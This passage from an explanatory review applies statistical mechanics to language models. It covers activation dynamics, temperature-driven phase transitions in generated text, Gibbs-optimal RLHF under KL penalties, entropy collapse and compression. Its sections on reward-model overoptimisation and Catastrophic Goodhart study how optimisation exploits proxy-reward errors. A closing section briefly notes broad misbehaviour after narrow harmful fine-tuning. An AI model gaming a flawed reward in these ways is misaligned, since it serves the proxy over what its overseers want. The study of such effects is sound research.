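The force $F$ is the average step at a given position, and $\eta_t$ is the part of the step that the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient $\alpha$, which measures how much of the previous step carries over, was 0.287 for the untrained runs and −0.001 for the trained models. In trained models, then, a document's position helps predict its next step, but the previous step adds almost nothing, which is one condition for a self-contained description.

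The forces also differed between trained and untrained networks. Near the trained models' common point, the average step in trained models pushed paths back toward that point in both directions, while in untrained networks it pushed them back in one direction and away in the other. These differences held in all 18 variations of the analysis the researchers tried, including leaving out each architecture in turn.

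But the pull towards the common point is weak. In the trained group, differences between paths shrink by about 1% per layer, or 28% over 30 layers. The unexplained part of a typical step is about twice as large as the force. The equation also assumes that any two layers have the same average effect on documents at the same position, although layers may do quite different things.

### How much of the phase diagram is built in?

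Song and colleagues divide the plane into a "working phase", where trained models stay, and a "drifting phase" around it. They found the boundary by labelling every deep-layer point from a trained model "working" and every one from an untrained run "drifting", then classifying each position by a weighted vote of its 2,000 nearest points. With this method, trained models will mostly lie in the working phase whatever the two phases mean physically. The tight grouping of the eight models and the difference in their dynamics are better evidence, because the labels don't guarantee either.

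Song and colleagues ran a more independent test on Pythia-1.4B, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was not among the eight. They measured 19 of the published copies saved throughout its 143,000 training steps. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer points in the working phase jumped from almost zero to a large majority, and the carry-over $\alpha$ fell to near zero.

The untrained copy at step 0 complicates this result, because 89% of its deep-layer points already lay in the working phase. Song and colleagues still assign it to the drifting phase because its path was moving steadily in one direction, and they acknowledge that position alone cannot determine the phase. The finished model is also far from the others, at $u = 0.63$ and $d_C = 27$, but the comparison is inexact because that model processed only 2,048 tokens per document.

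They interpret the jump during training as a phase transition. There is no saved copy of the model between steps 256 and 512, so the change may have been gradual within that interval. They followed only one model through training and could not check whether the change sharpens in larger systems, which the usual tests for a phase transition require. The rate at which nearby paths converge did not jump.

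The link to behaviour is weaker still. For five models, Song and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of the 96 documents a token came from, using only its vector. The classifier did better when

$$E = \frac{u}{\sqrt{d_C}+u}$$

was larger. This quantity is roughly the average similarity between two tokens of the same document, so the result confirms that $u$ and $d_C$ measure how recognisable a document is. It doesn't reveal whether the model will answer a question correctly or refuse a request. Seven of the eight models had only learned to continue text, while the eighth had received further training after that stage. All eight lie in the same region, so being there says little about how a model has learned to respond. A stronger test would push a trained model's activations out of the region and check whether its writing changes in a predictable way.

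### From repetition to disorder

Sampling temperature is a control parameter for generated text. Small language models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, and they produce nonsense at high ones. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) argue in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* that a phase transition separates the two.

They generated texts with Pythia-160M, a smaller model from the same series, and replaced the words with 18 tags for parts of speech and spaces. They then measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another $\Delta t$ tags later:

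$$C(\Delta t) = P(\text{proper noun at both positions}) - P(\text{at the first})\,P(\text{at the second}).$$

At a temperature of 0.4, this correlation levelled off above zero, so even distant parts of a text remained related. At 1.6 it fell towards zero. At 1 it fell as a power law, roughly $\Delta t^{-0.2}$, so the distance must grow 32-fold for the correlation to halve. The model's training text shows a similar slow decline.

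To see how this depends on the length of the text, the researchers calculated

$$\tau = N\,\operatorname{Var}(m),$$

where $m$ is the fraction of proper nouns in a text of $N$ tags, and the variance is taken over many generated texts. For independent coin tosses, the variance of the fraction of heads shrinks as $1/N$, so $\tau$ stays constant. Above a temperature of about 1, $\tau$ indeed levelled off in longer texts. Below it, $\tau$ grew in proportion to $N$, so the variance didn't shrink at all.

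At low temperature, one text may repeat a phrase with two proper nouns while another repeats a phrase with none. Making the texts longer doesn't bring their fractions of proper nouns closer together, because the repetitions aren't independent samples. The temperature alone therefore doesn't predict the fraction in a single text. Even at a temperature of 1, if the correlation falls as $\Delta t^{-0.2}$, the variance of the fraction shrinks so slowly that a text a thousand times as long would still have a quarter of the original variance.

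The repetitions have different periods. A phrase that repeats every nine tags produces peaks at multiples of 1/9 in the text's frequency spectrum. When Nakaishi and colleagues averaged the spectra of many low-temperature texts, the number of peaks grew in proportion to text length, whereas a system with one simple cycle would have a fixed number of peaks.

Neither pattern was present at the start of training. Around step 32, the model mostly repeated single words or line breaks. At a low temperature, $\tau$ began to grow with text length after about 100 training steps, while the number of peaks did so only after about 1,000. Song and colleagues saw activations change between steps 256 and 512, but in a different model, Pythia-1.4B, so the two studies don't establish whether the changes in activations and text are connected.

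Nakaishi and colleagues found similar behaviour in $\tau$ for Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and for small models trained on five other languages. They also found it when they recorded only whether each character was a space, so the tagging software did not cause it.

They conclude that natural language itself lies near a critical point. As further evidence, they report that the model fits real text best at a temperature close to 1. But training minimises the prediction loss at a temperature of exactly 1, so a well-trained model should fit best there with or without a transition. A good model should also reproduce any power-law correlations in real text at that temperature. The difference between the two sides of the transition is stronger evidence, particularly the growth of $\tau$ with text length.

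Text length is the system size here, but a fixed model cannot have a true transition in the limit of infinite length. Each token depends on only a limited number of earlier tokens, and at any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next. The model will therefore eventually leave any loop, just as a chain of spins with short-range interactions eventually loses its order, though this may take far more text than people would ever generate. The claim of a transition makes sense as an approximation for texts shorter than the model's context window, or for a series of models with increasingly long windows.

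Nakaishi and colleagues also note that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even at temperatures well below 1. They suggest that larger context windows and heuristics may keep the text natural for longer than practical tasks require. If so, the transition seen in Pythia may have little effect on newer models at ordinary text lengths.

### A grammar with power laws at every temperature

Physicists often treat power-law correlations as a sign of a critical point, because a magnet has them at its transition temperature. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) show in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that this inference can fail for language, using an artificial language whose exact probabilities they can calculate.

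Each text starts as a single symbol, which turns into two. Each of those turns into two more, and after ten generations there are 1,024 tokens. The language has 16 symbols, and each can produce 16 pairs, with probabilities that the researchers draw at random and then keep fixed. No two symbols can produce the same pair. Because the tree of symbols always has the same shape, the researchers can calculate the exact probability of the next token from all the earlier ones.

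They then applied a sampling temperature to these probabilities, as one would with a language model. The resulting text is what a model would write if it had learned the language perfectly. For each temperature, they generated 20 million texts and measured the *mutual information* between the last token and earlier ones, which is the number of bits that one token reveals about the other.

Mutual information fell roughly as a power of distance at every temperature tested. Raising the temperature smoothly weakened the correlations and made them fall faster with distance. There was no plateau at low temperatures and no clear change to exponential decay at high ones. A power law always fitted better than an exponential, though only slightly at the lowest temperatures. At high temperatures, the signal soon disappeared into sampling noise, sometimes leaving only three distance levels to fit.

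The tree explains why power laws are so common here. In a simplified version with two symbols, each symbol is a spin that tends to agree with its parent, and every link between parent and child multiplies the correlation by a factor $q$. Doubling the distance between two tokens adds about two links to the path through their common ancestor, so the correlation falls by the same factor, $q^2$, with each doubling. The result is a power law. Mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so it falls as

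$$I(r) \propto r^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = -\frac{4\ln q}{\ln 2},$$

where $r$ is the distance between the tokens and $\alpha$ is now the exponent of the decline. If $q = 0.8$, ten doublings reduce the correlation to about 1% of its starting value. On a chain with the same loss at every token, 1,024 steps would reduce it to about $10^{-99}$.

This undermines the argument that natural language must be critical because its correlations follow a power law, since hierarchical structure can also produce power-law correlations. It doesn't refute the measurements in Pythia, where the correlations reached a plateau at low temperatures, as they never did in the grammar. Kühn and Rosenow say their result does not rule out a transition in real language models.

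The two studies also measure different things in different languages. The grammar has a fixed tree and only 16 symbols, and mutual information between pairs of tokens misses patterns that involve many tokens at once. A trained transformer can also copy earlier phrases with its induction heads, and this might cause the loops at low temperatures, but neither study tests it. Kühn and Rosenow cite a different kind of artificial language, with context-dependent rules, that does have a phase transition when a temperature-like parameter of the grammar changes.

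The behavior at high temperatures is less certain. Correlations should decay exponentially in an ordinary disordered phase, but Nakaishi and colleagues could not tell whether they did in Pythia, even at a temperature of 1.6. Kühn and Rosenow point out that an earlier version of the paper reported that power laws could persist throughout a disordered phase. The case for a transition near a temperature of 1 therefore depends mostly on how $\tau$ changes with text length.

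### A change that needs no interaction

A rapid change with temperature can also happen without any relation between words. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues looked for rapid changes without choosing a property of the text in advance. They generated texts at many temperatures and calculated how well an ideal observer could tell whether a text was generated just below or just above a given temperature. A peak in this score marks a rapid change in the model's output.

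With one prompt to Pythia-70M, the score peaked at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Arnold and colleagues describe the output as "frozen" below the first peak, coherent between the two, and disordered above the second. Other prompts gave different results, often with a change near a temperature of 1, a change at a much lower temperature, or both.

Arnold and colleagues write that the change near 0.5 is "perhaps better described as a crossover". They saw a similar change in a model that draws each word independently, according to its overall frequency. Such a model has no interactions between words that could make them change together.

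Even a single choice between two tokens can produce a peak. If each token's energy is minus its score and the two scores differ by 1, the average energy changes fastest at a temperature of about 0.42. Drawing many tokens independently adds these changes together but never makes them more abrupt. The experiment also used texts of only ten tokens, so it couldn't test whether the change sharpens with length. It doesn't contradict the result of Nakaishi and colleagues, who measured correlations over hundreds of tags.

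### Why sampling temperature is not physical temperature

Arnold and colleagues also measured something impossible in an ordinary system at thermal equilibrium. They defined the energy of a whole text as minus the logarithm of its probability at a sampling temperature of 1, so that more probable texts have lower energy. At some low temperatures, cooling the model further *raised* the average energy. In a Gibbs distribution with fixed energies, the average energy changes with temperature at a rate of

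$$\frac{d\langle E\rangle}{dT} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E)}{T^2},$$

which can never be negative.

A language with only three texts shows how this happens. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations, and B has one. The two texts that start with A each have probability 0.3 and energy 1.20. The text that starts with B has probability 0.4 and energy 0.92, so it is the most probable text even though A is the more probable first token.

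At a temperature near zero, the model always takes the more probable first token, A, and ends with a text of probability 0.3. A physical system would settle in its lowest-energy state, which is the text that begins with B.

| Temperature | Chance of B's text, sampling token by token | Average energy | Chance of B's text, Gibbs distribution over texts | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.09 | 40% | 1.09 |
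| 0.5 | 31% | 1.12 | 47% | 1.07 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 1.20 | 100% | 0.92 |

The difference comes from entropy. A's probability of 0.6 includes both of its continuations, so its token energy, $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$, is a free energy at a temperature of 1, equal to each text's energy of 1.20 minus an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. In a physical system, cooling reduces the contribution of entropy, and A would lose its advantage over B below a temperature of about 0.42. Token sampling uses the whole 0.51 as energy, so cooling increases A's advantage.

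Changing the sampling temperature cannot always fix this. Matching the Gibbs distribution over texts at temperature 0.5 would require raising the sampling temperature for the first token to about 3.4. At Gibbs temperatures below 0.42, B's text has a probability above one half, which no positive sampling temperature can reproduce because A's token score is higher. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) proves that, for some distributions, even a separate temperature at every step cannot reproduce a Gibbs distribution over whole texts.

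The kind of text a model is most likely to write at temperature $T$ is not generally the kind that minimises energy minus $T$ times entropy. Sampling temperature can still be a control parameter, and text written one token at a time can still change abruptly as the temperature varies. Nakaishi and colleagues located their transition by measuring texts, without using a free energy.

One can sample from a Gibbs distribution over whole texts without calculating its normalising sum, which covers an astronomical number of texts. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* does this by generating candidate texts and rejecting some of them. Sampling over whole texts is closer to statistical mechanics, but it doesn't necessarily produce better writing. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, studied a related choice for methods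 that exclude unlikely tokens, which can rescale the remaining probabilities after each token or only once for the whole text. Rescaling once avoids the distortion that token-by-token rescaling introduces, but it gave worse results in most of their tests with Pythia models.

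## Can the theory predict how a model behaves under a constraint?

A standard way of training chatbots aims for a Gibbs distribution over whole texts, which sampling temperature does not produce. Developers reward the model for good answers and constrain it with a KL penalty for moving away from the model it was before. Statistical mechanics gives an exact formula for the best possible result under this penalty, but training may not reach that result, and the reward may not measure the right thing. Developers can also impose other constraints, such as generating a limited number of answers and keeping the best, or shrinking a model by deleting some weights and rounding the rest. For compressed weights, exact results exist only for the perceptron.

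### The exact answer for a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the old model writes the text $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability under the new model, and $r(x)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $b$ is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the new model gives up half of its old output and writes the other half twice as often, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

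Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best new distribution is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}}{Z}.$$

To see why, solve this for the reward, which gives $r = b\ln(\pi^* Z/\pi_0)$, and put the result into the objective. The $\pi_0$ terms cancel and leave

$$b\ln Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is constant, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for whole trajectories of AI agents.

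This is a Gibbs distribution with energy $-r$ and temperature $b$, and the old probabilities act like multiplicities. Suppose a model has three possible outputs with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The outputs behave like 100 microstates, of which 90 have energy 0, nine have energy −1 and one has energy −3. At $b = 1$ the weights are 0.90, 0.09 × 2.72 = 0.24 and 0.01 × 20.1 = 0.20, so the third output's share rises from 1% to about 15%.

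| Penalty weight $b$ | Output with reward 0 | Output with reward 1 | Output with reward 3 | Average reward | KL from old model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 82% | 14% | 4% | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 2.28 | 2.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 2.99 | 4.57 | 0.03 |

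The third output goes from rare to dominant as $b$ falls from 1 to 0.5, but with only three outputs this is a smooth crossover. A phase transition would need a series of increasingly long texts. For example, if a good text of length $N$ had reward $\rho N$ and old probability $e^{-kN}$, its odds relative to an ordinary text with no reward would be about $e^{N(\rho/b-k)}$. The switch at $b = \rho/k$ would sharpen as $N$ grew.

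At $b = 0$, only the best output has any probability. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

Limiting the number of samples has a different effect from the penalty. If the old model writes $n$ answers and a judge keeps the best, no text can become more than $n$ times as likely as before. In the example, the judge picks the third output with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, so it takes 127 samples to reach the 72% that the penalty gives at $b = 0.5$. With that many samples, the judge almost never picks the first output, which still has a 16% probability under the penalty.

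The Gibbs formula also predicts how much reward a given KL divergence buys. If the old model's rewards follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplying by $e^{r/b}$ moves the whole curve up by $\sigma^2/b$ without changing its width. The KL divergence is $\sigma^2/2b^2$, and eliminating $b$ gives

$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) that no method can do better with Gaussian rewards. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which reward rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ during training, and they admit that their account does not yet explain this. The Gaussian calculation explains the pattern, provided that training passes close to the Gibbs distributions.

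### When the reward is only a proxy

In practice the reward usually comes from a reward model, which is trained to imitate human judgements and makes mistakes. The formula describes how to maximise this proxy, even where it is wrong.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

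With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value when the KL divergence is four times as large. Under reinforcement learning, the score declines more slowly and returns to its starting value at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small changes.

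Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial and error, but they tested one of them on new data. They settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so it rose from about 6 to about 10. The formula predicted the new scores accurately. Its coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could estimate the peak gold score for different sizes.

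Only part of this follows from the Gibbs formula. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise. Optimisation then raises both the gold score and the noise in proportion to their variances, so if the variances are equal, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy. This accounts for the rising term $\alpha d$. But under these assumptions the gold score never falls, so the $\beta$ term remains an empirical fit that needs another explanation, such as errors that depend on the quality of the answer.

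KL divergence is also an incomplete control parameter. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, but the two methods looked more alike in a plot of gold scores against proxy scores. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without improving the scores.

An explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence the model had reached. The penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

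*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning formula on methods that learn from preferred answers without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the best-of-$n$ form, fitted about equally well, so these data give no reason to prefer the logarithmic formula.

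Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. In their model, every answer has an independent Gaussian reward, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers. The best of that many Gaussian draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above the mean. Together with the KL limit, this makes the achievable gain grow roughly as

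$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ \mathrm{KL})}.$$

A developer who multiplies the comparisons by ten should therefore allow only a fixed amount of extra divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. When the preference labels were noisy, $\ln M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearer with the larger proxies. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model against the proxies. This method comes close to the exact Gibbs distribution, but it leaves out everything that can go wrong in training.

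### Rare errors and small KL budgets

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether a small enough KL divergence keeps the damage small depends on how often the proxy reward has enormous errors. The paper defines the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new model could write answers with errors above $t$ with probability $1/t$ instead. The average error of these answers is $2t$, so this raises the average proxy reward by about 2, however large $t$ is. The KL divergence between the two models is 0.036 for $t = 100$ and 0.0008 for $t = 10{,}000$. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the same gain would need a divergence of at least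 2.

The reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero. The true value stays near the old model's average, because almost all answers are unchanged and the scores of the rest come from error. The Gibbs formula also fails here, because the sum $Z$ contains $e^{U/b}$, which grows faster than a heavy tail shrinks. $Z$ is then infinite for every $b$, and no optimal distribution exists.

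Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal model's true value grows without limit as $b$ falls to zero if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper bound.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked approximately Gaussian, but scores for random token strings were ambiguous for one of the reward models. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found none worth exploiting. Producing the best string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

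These results make the catastrophic case look unlikely for the two models tested. There are also only finitely many texts of limited length, so no reward on them can strictly be heavy-tailed, although it can be close enough to matter. But the safe condition requires errors to be independent of true value as well as light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent. The falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured also suggest this, since light-tailed independent errors should let the true value keep rising. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that bad solutions exist, and which solution a model reaches depends on the training.

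### Reward and entropy during training

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways a model can go wrong. The target distribution $\pi^*$ may be bad, or training may fail to reach it. Training may fail because the network cannot represent $\pi^*$. It may also fail because reinforcement learning trains on answers the current model generates, so it cannot reinforce an excellent answer that the model never generates.

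An idealised training run follows the Gibbs formula. Suppose each step raises every output's score by $\eta$ times its reward, as natural policy gradient does if each output has its own adjustable score. After $k$ steps, the distribution is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{\eta k r}$. This is the optimum for a KL penalty of weight $b = 1/(\eta k)$, so training without a penalty amounts to slow cooling towards $b = 0$, where the entropy is zero.

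Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between reward and entropy in real runs. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They used neither a KL penalty nor any other means of preserving entropy. With $H$ for the average entropy of the next token and $R$ for accuracy on validation problems, the results followed

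$$R = c - a\,e^{H}.$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ depend on the model and its training data. When the entropy $H$ reaches zero, accuracy should stop at the ceiling $c - a$. If $a = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$, for example, accuracy is 24% at $H = 0.6$ and 38% at $H = 0.1$, and it cannot pass 40%. On average, 73% of the models' entropy loss and 76% of their gains came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200. Their average error for the final accuracy was 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. The constants were nearly the same for all three training algorithms they used, and changed smoothly with model size. This method does forecast behaviour from one macroscopic quantity, though it does so by extending a curve fitted to the early steps of the same run.

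The theory explains why entropy usually falls. In a small step of the idealised method, its change is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln\pi,\,r).$$

Rewarding likely outputs lowers the entropy, and rewarding rare ones raises it. In the three-output example, the best output starts out rare, so entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.86 before it collapses, while reward rises throughout. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive in their runs, so their relation seems to describe models that already tend to favour correct answers.

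*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a more general version for exponential reweighting. Suppose the number of strategies whose reward is within $g$ of the best grows as $g^\kappa$, much like the volume near a solution in Watanabe's theory. At temperature $b$, the typical shortfall from the best reward is proportional to $b$, and the number of strategies still in use is proportional to $b^\kappa$. The logarithm of the shortfall therefore rises linearly with entropy, with slope $1/\kappa$. The relation Cui and colleagues found is the case $\kappa = 1$.

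But this derivation uses entropy over strategies, whereas Cui and colleagues measured entropy over tokens. A model can settle on one method of solving a problem and still vary the wording. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* constructs a case in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while strategy entropy falls from 2.77 to 2.14. The derivation therefore offers a possible explanation for the curve, but it does not establish that the explanation applies to token entropy.

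Other experiments show that the ceiling is not a fixed limit of the model. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an adjustable reward for entropy, which kept entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising and overtook a run in which entropy collapsed. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 to 0.63. Cui and colleagues restricted their relation to runs without such intervention and did not claim it was universal, so these results limit its reach but do not contradict it.

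The training algorithm also changes the entropy. Common training methods cap how far one update can move a token's probability. When Jin and colleagues loosened the upper cap from 20% to 28%, rare tokens with good results could gain more, and entropy rose during training. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the caps' effect on entropy and uses them to control it. The caps can therefore make a model lose some entropy without gaining reward.

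Two papers from 2026 give more reason to doubt that entropy is a good guide to performance. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, several methods held entropy at a moderate level and still did much worse than one that controlled how entropy changed over time. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. The best method reached 77% with the larger model.

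*Not All Entropy Is Equal* also reports a failure that no smooth relation between reward and entropy would predict. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, a method Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy, solved 60.8% of the problems at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and it had almost stopped giving a final answer in the required format. Because nearly every attempt now failed, rewards differed too little between attempts for the model to learn much from them, and it did not recover.

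### Fewer and coarser weights

Compression restricts the weights instead of the outputs. *Pruning* deletes weights or whole layers, and *quantisation* rounds each weight to one of a few values, such as one of 16 when each weight is stored in 4 bits.

Statistical mechanics predicted in advance that a perceptron can fit at most 0.83 random labels per weight when every weight must be ±1. But this limit applies to the best possible ±1 weights, and compression usually starts from a trained network.

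The overlap formula from the teacher-student model also predicts how often a perceptron's answers change when its weights are pruned or reduced to their signs. Suppose a large perceptron has Gaussian weights and the ones smallest in magnitude are deleted. If the remaining weights hold a share $s$ of the weight vector's squared length, the overlap between the pruned and original perceptrons is $\sqrt{s}$, and they disagree on a random input with probability $\arccos(\sqrt{s})/\pi$. The share of changed answers rises without a sudden jump, from 9% when half the weights are deleted to 27% at 90% and 41% at 99%. Replacing every weight by its sign changes 21% of the answers.

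Deep networks can fail abruptly as their weights are deleted. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) found this in two image classifiers, using several pruning methods. A vision transformer collapsed after losing about 60% of its weights, while VGG16, an older design, still worked after losing 94% but had failed by 99.5%. The failure point varied with the model and the pruning settings, and the damage was concentrated in a few layers. The total share of deleted weights is therefore too crude a control parameter to locate the failure point, because it ignores where in the network the weights are deleted.

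Rounding does not necessarily make a model's performance drop suddenly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) applied 4-bit rounding to the attention heads that language models use to retrieve information from their context. Other parts of a network can make up for some of the damage, but in both families of models, a greater share of the damage reached the output in the larger ones. The paper reports this trend with model size but no sharp threshold.

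*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) comes closer to predicting behaviour in advance. It tracks the decision margin, which measures how strongly a model favours one answer over the others, from layer to layer. In an intact model, the margin stays small through a "silent phase" and then rises abruptly. Performance usually held up when only layers after this rise were removed, but collapsed when pruning reached into the silent phase.

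In Qwen3-4B the rise comes at layer 30, so only about the last sixth of the network can be removed, and the model failed after little pruning. Across models and tasks, an earlier rise was correlated with greater tolerance of pruning. A developer could measure the depth of the rise before removing any layers, which makes it useful for comparing models. But the paper treats this correlation as preliminary. It ranks models by robustness and does not derive how many layers a new model can lose before it fails. It also calls the rise a phase transition without running the tests that would distinguish one from a crossover.

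## Why can an average fail to predict what one model does?

Statistical mechanics mostly predicts averages for models, such as the loss over many texts. Models with the same average can behave differently, and some behaviour is too rare to affect the average. The average also covers only the inputs used to calculate it, while hostile users look for others. Researchers can forecast some rare behaviour from small samples if later inputs resemble the ones they tested. But experts failed to predict that training a model on one narrow kind of harmful data can make it misbehave broadly.

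### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On new examples of the same kind, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

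The researchers then tested whether the copies had learned any grammar. For example, a model needs grammar to tell that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", because both sentences use the same words.

| Test | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Same words in a misleading arrangement (five constructions) | 5% | 28% | 55% |
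| One of the five: subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Another of the five: passive sentence turned into an active one | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Luck cannot explain the third row's standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If every copy had the same 19% chance of getting each question right, independently of the other questions, scores would vary this much only on a test of about five questions.

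When differences in test error between training runs are small, they can come largely from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on one task. For the smaller model, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set is only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures are 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation came from real differences between the trained models.

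A score on the ordinary test defines a macrostate, and the 100 copies are microstates that share it. In statistics, a *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that members of this set can still give different answers in individual cases. Two models that each answer 84% of the questions correctly could disagree on up to 32% of them.

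In the perceptron calculations, nearly all students that fit the data have almost the same error, but only on inputs like those in training. Whether the average predicts what one model does depends on the quantity measured. In the table, the average predicts individual copies for the first and last rows, where the copies hardly differ, but not for the middle two.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss surface has many minima that are equally attractive to training, so small chance differences determine which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later supporting evidence that the copies that used grammar lie in a different basin of the loss surface from those that relied on shared words. An average over both groups may not describe a typical member of either.

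More recent language models show a similar contrast between stable averages and variable details. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 between random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models' predictions for each token. Models with different seeds first became more alike during training, then rapidly diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare tokens and content words than for common tokens and function words such as "the".

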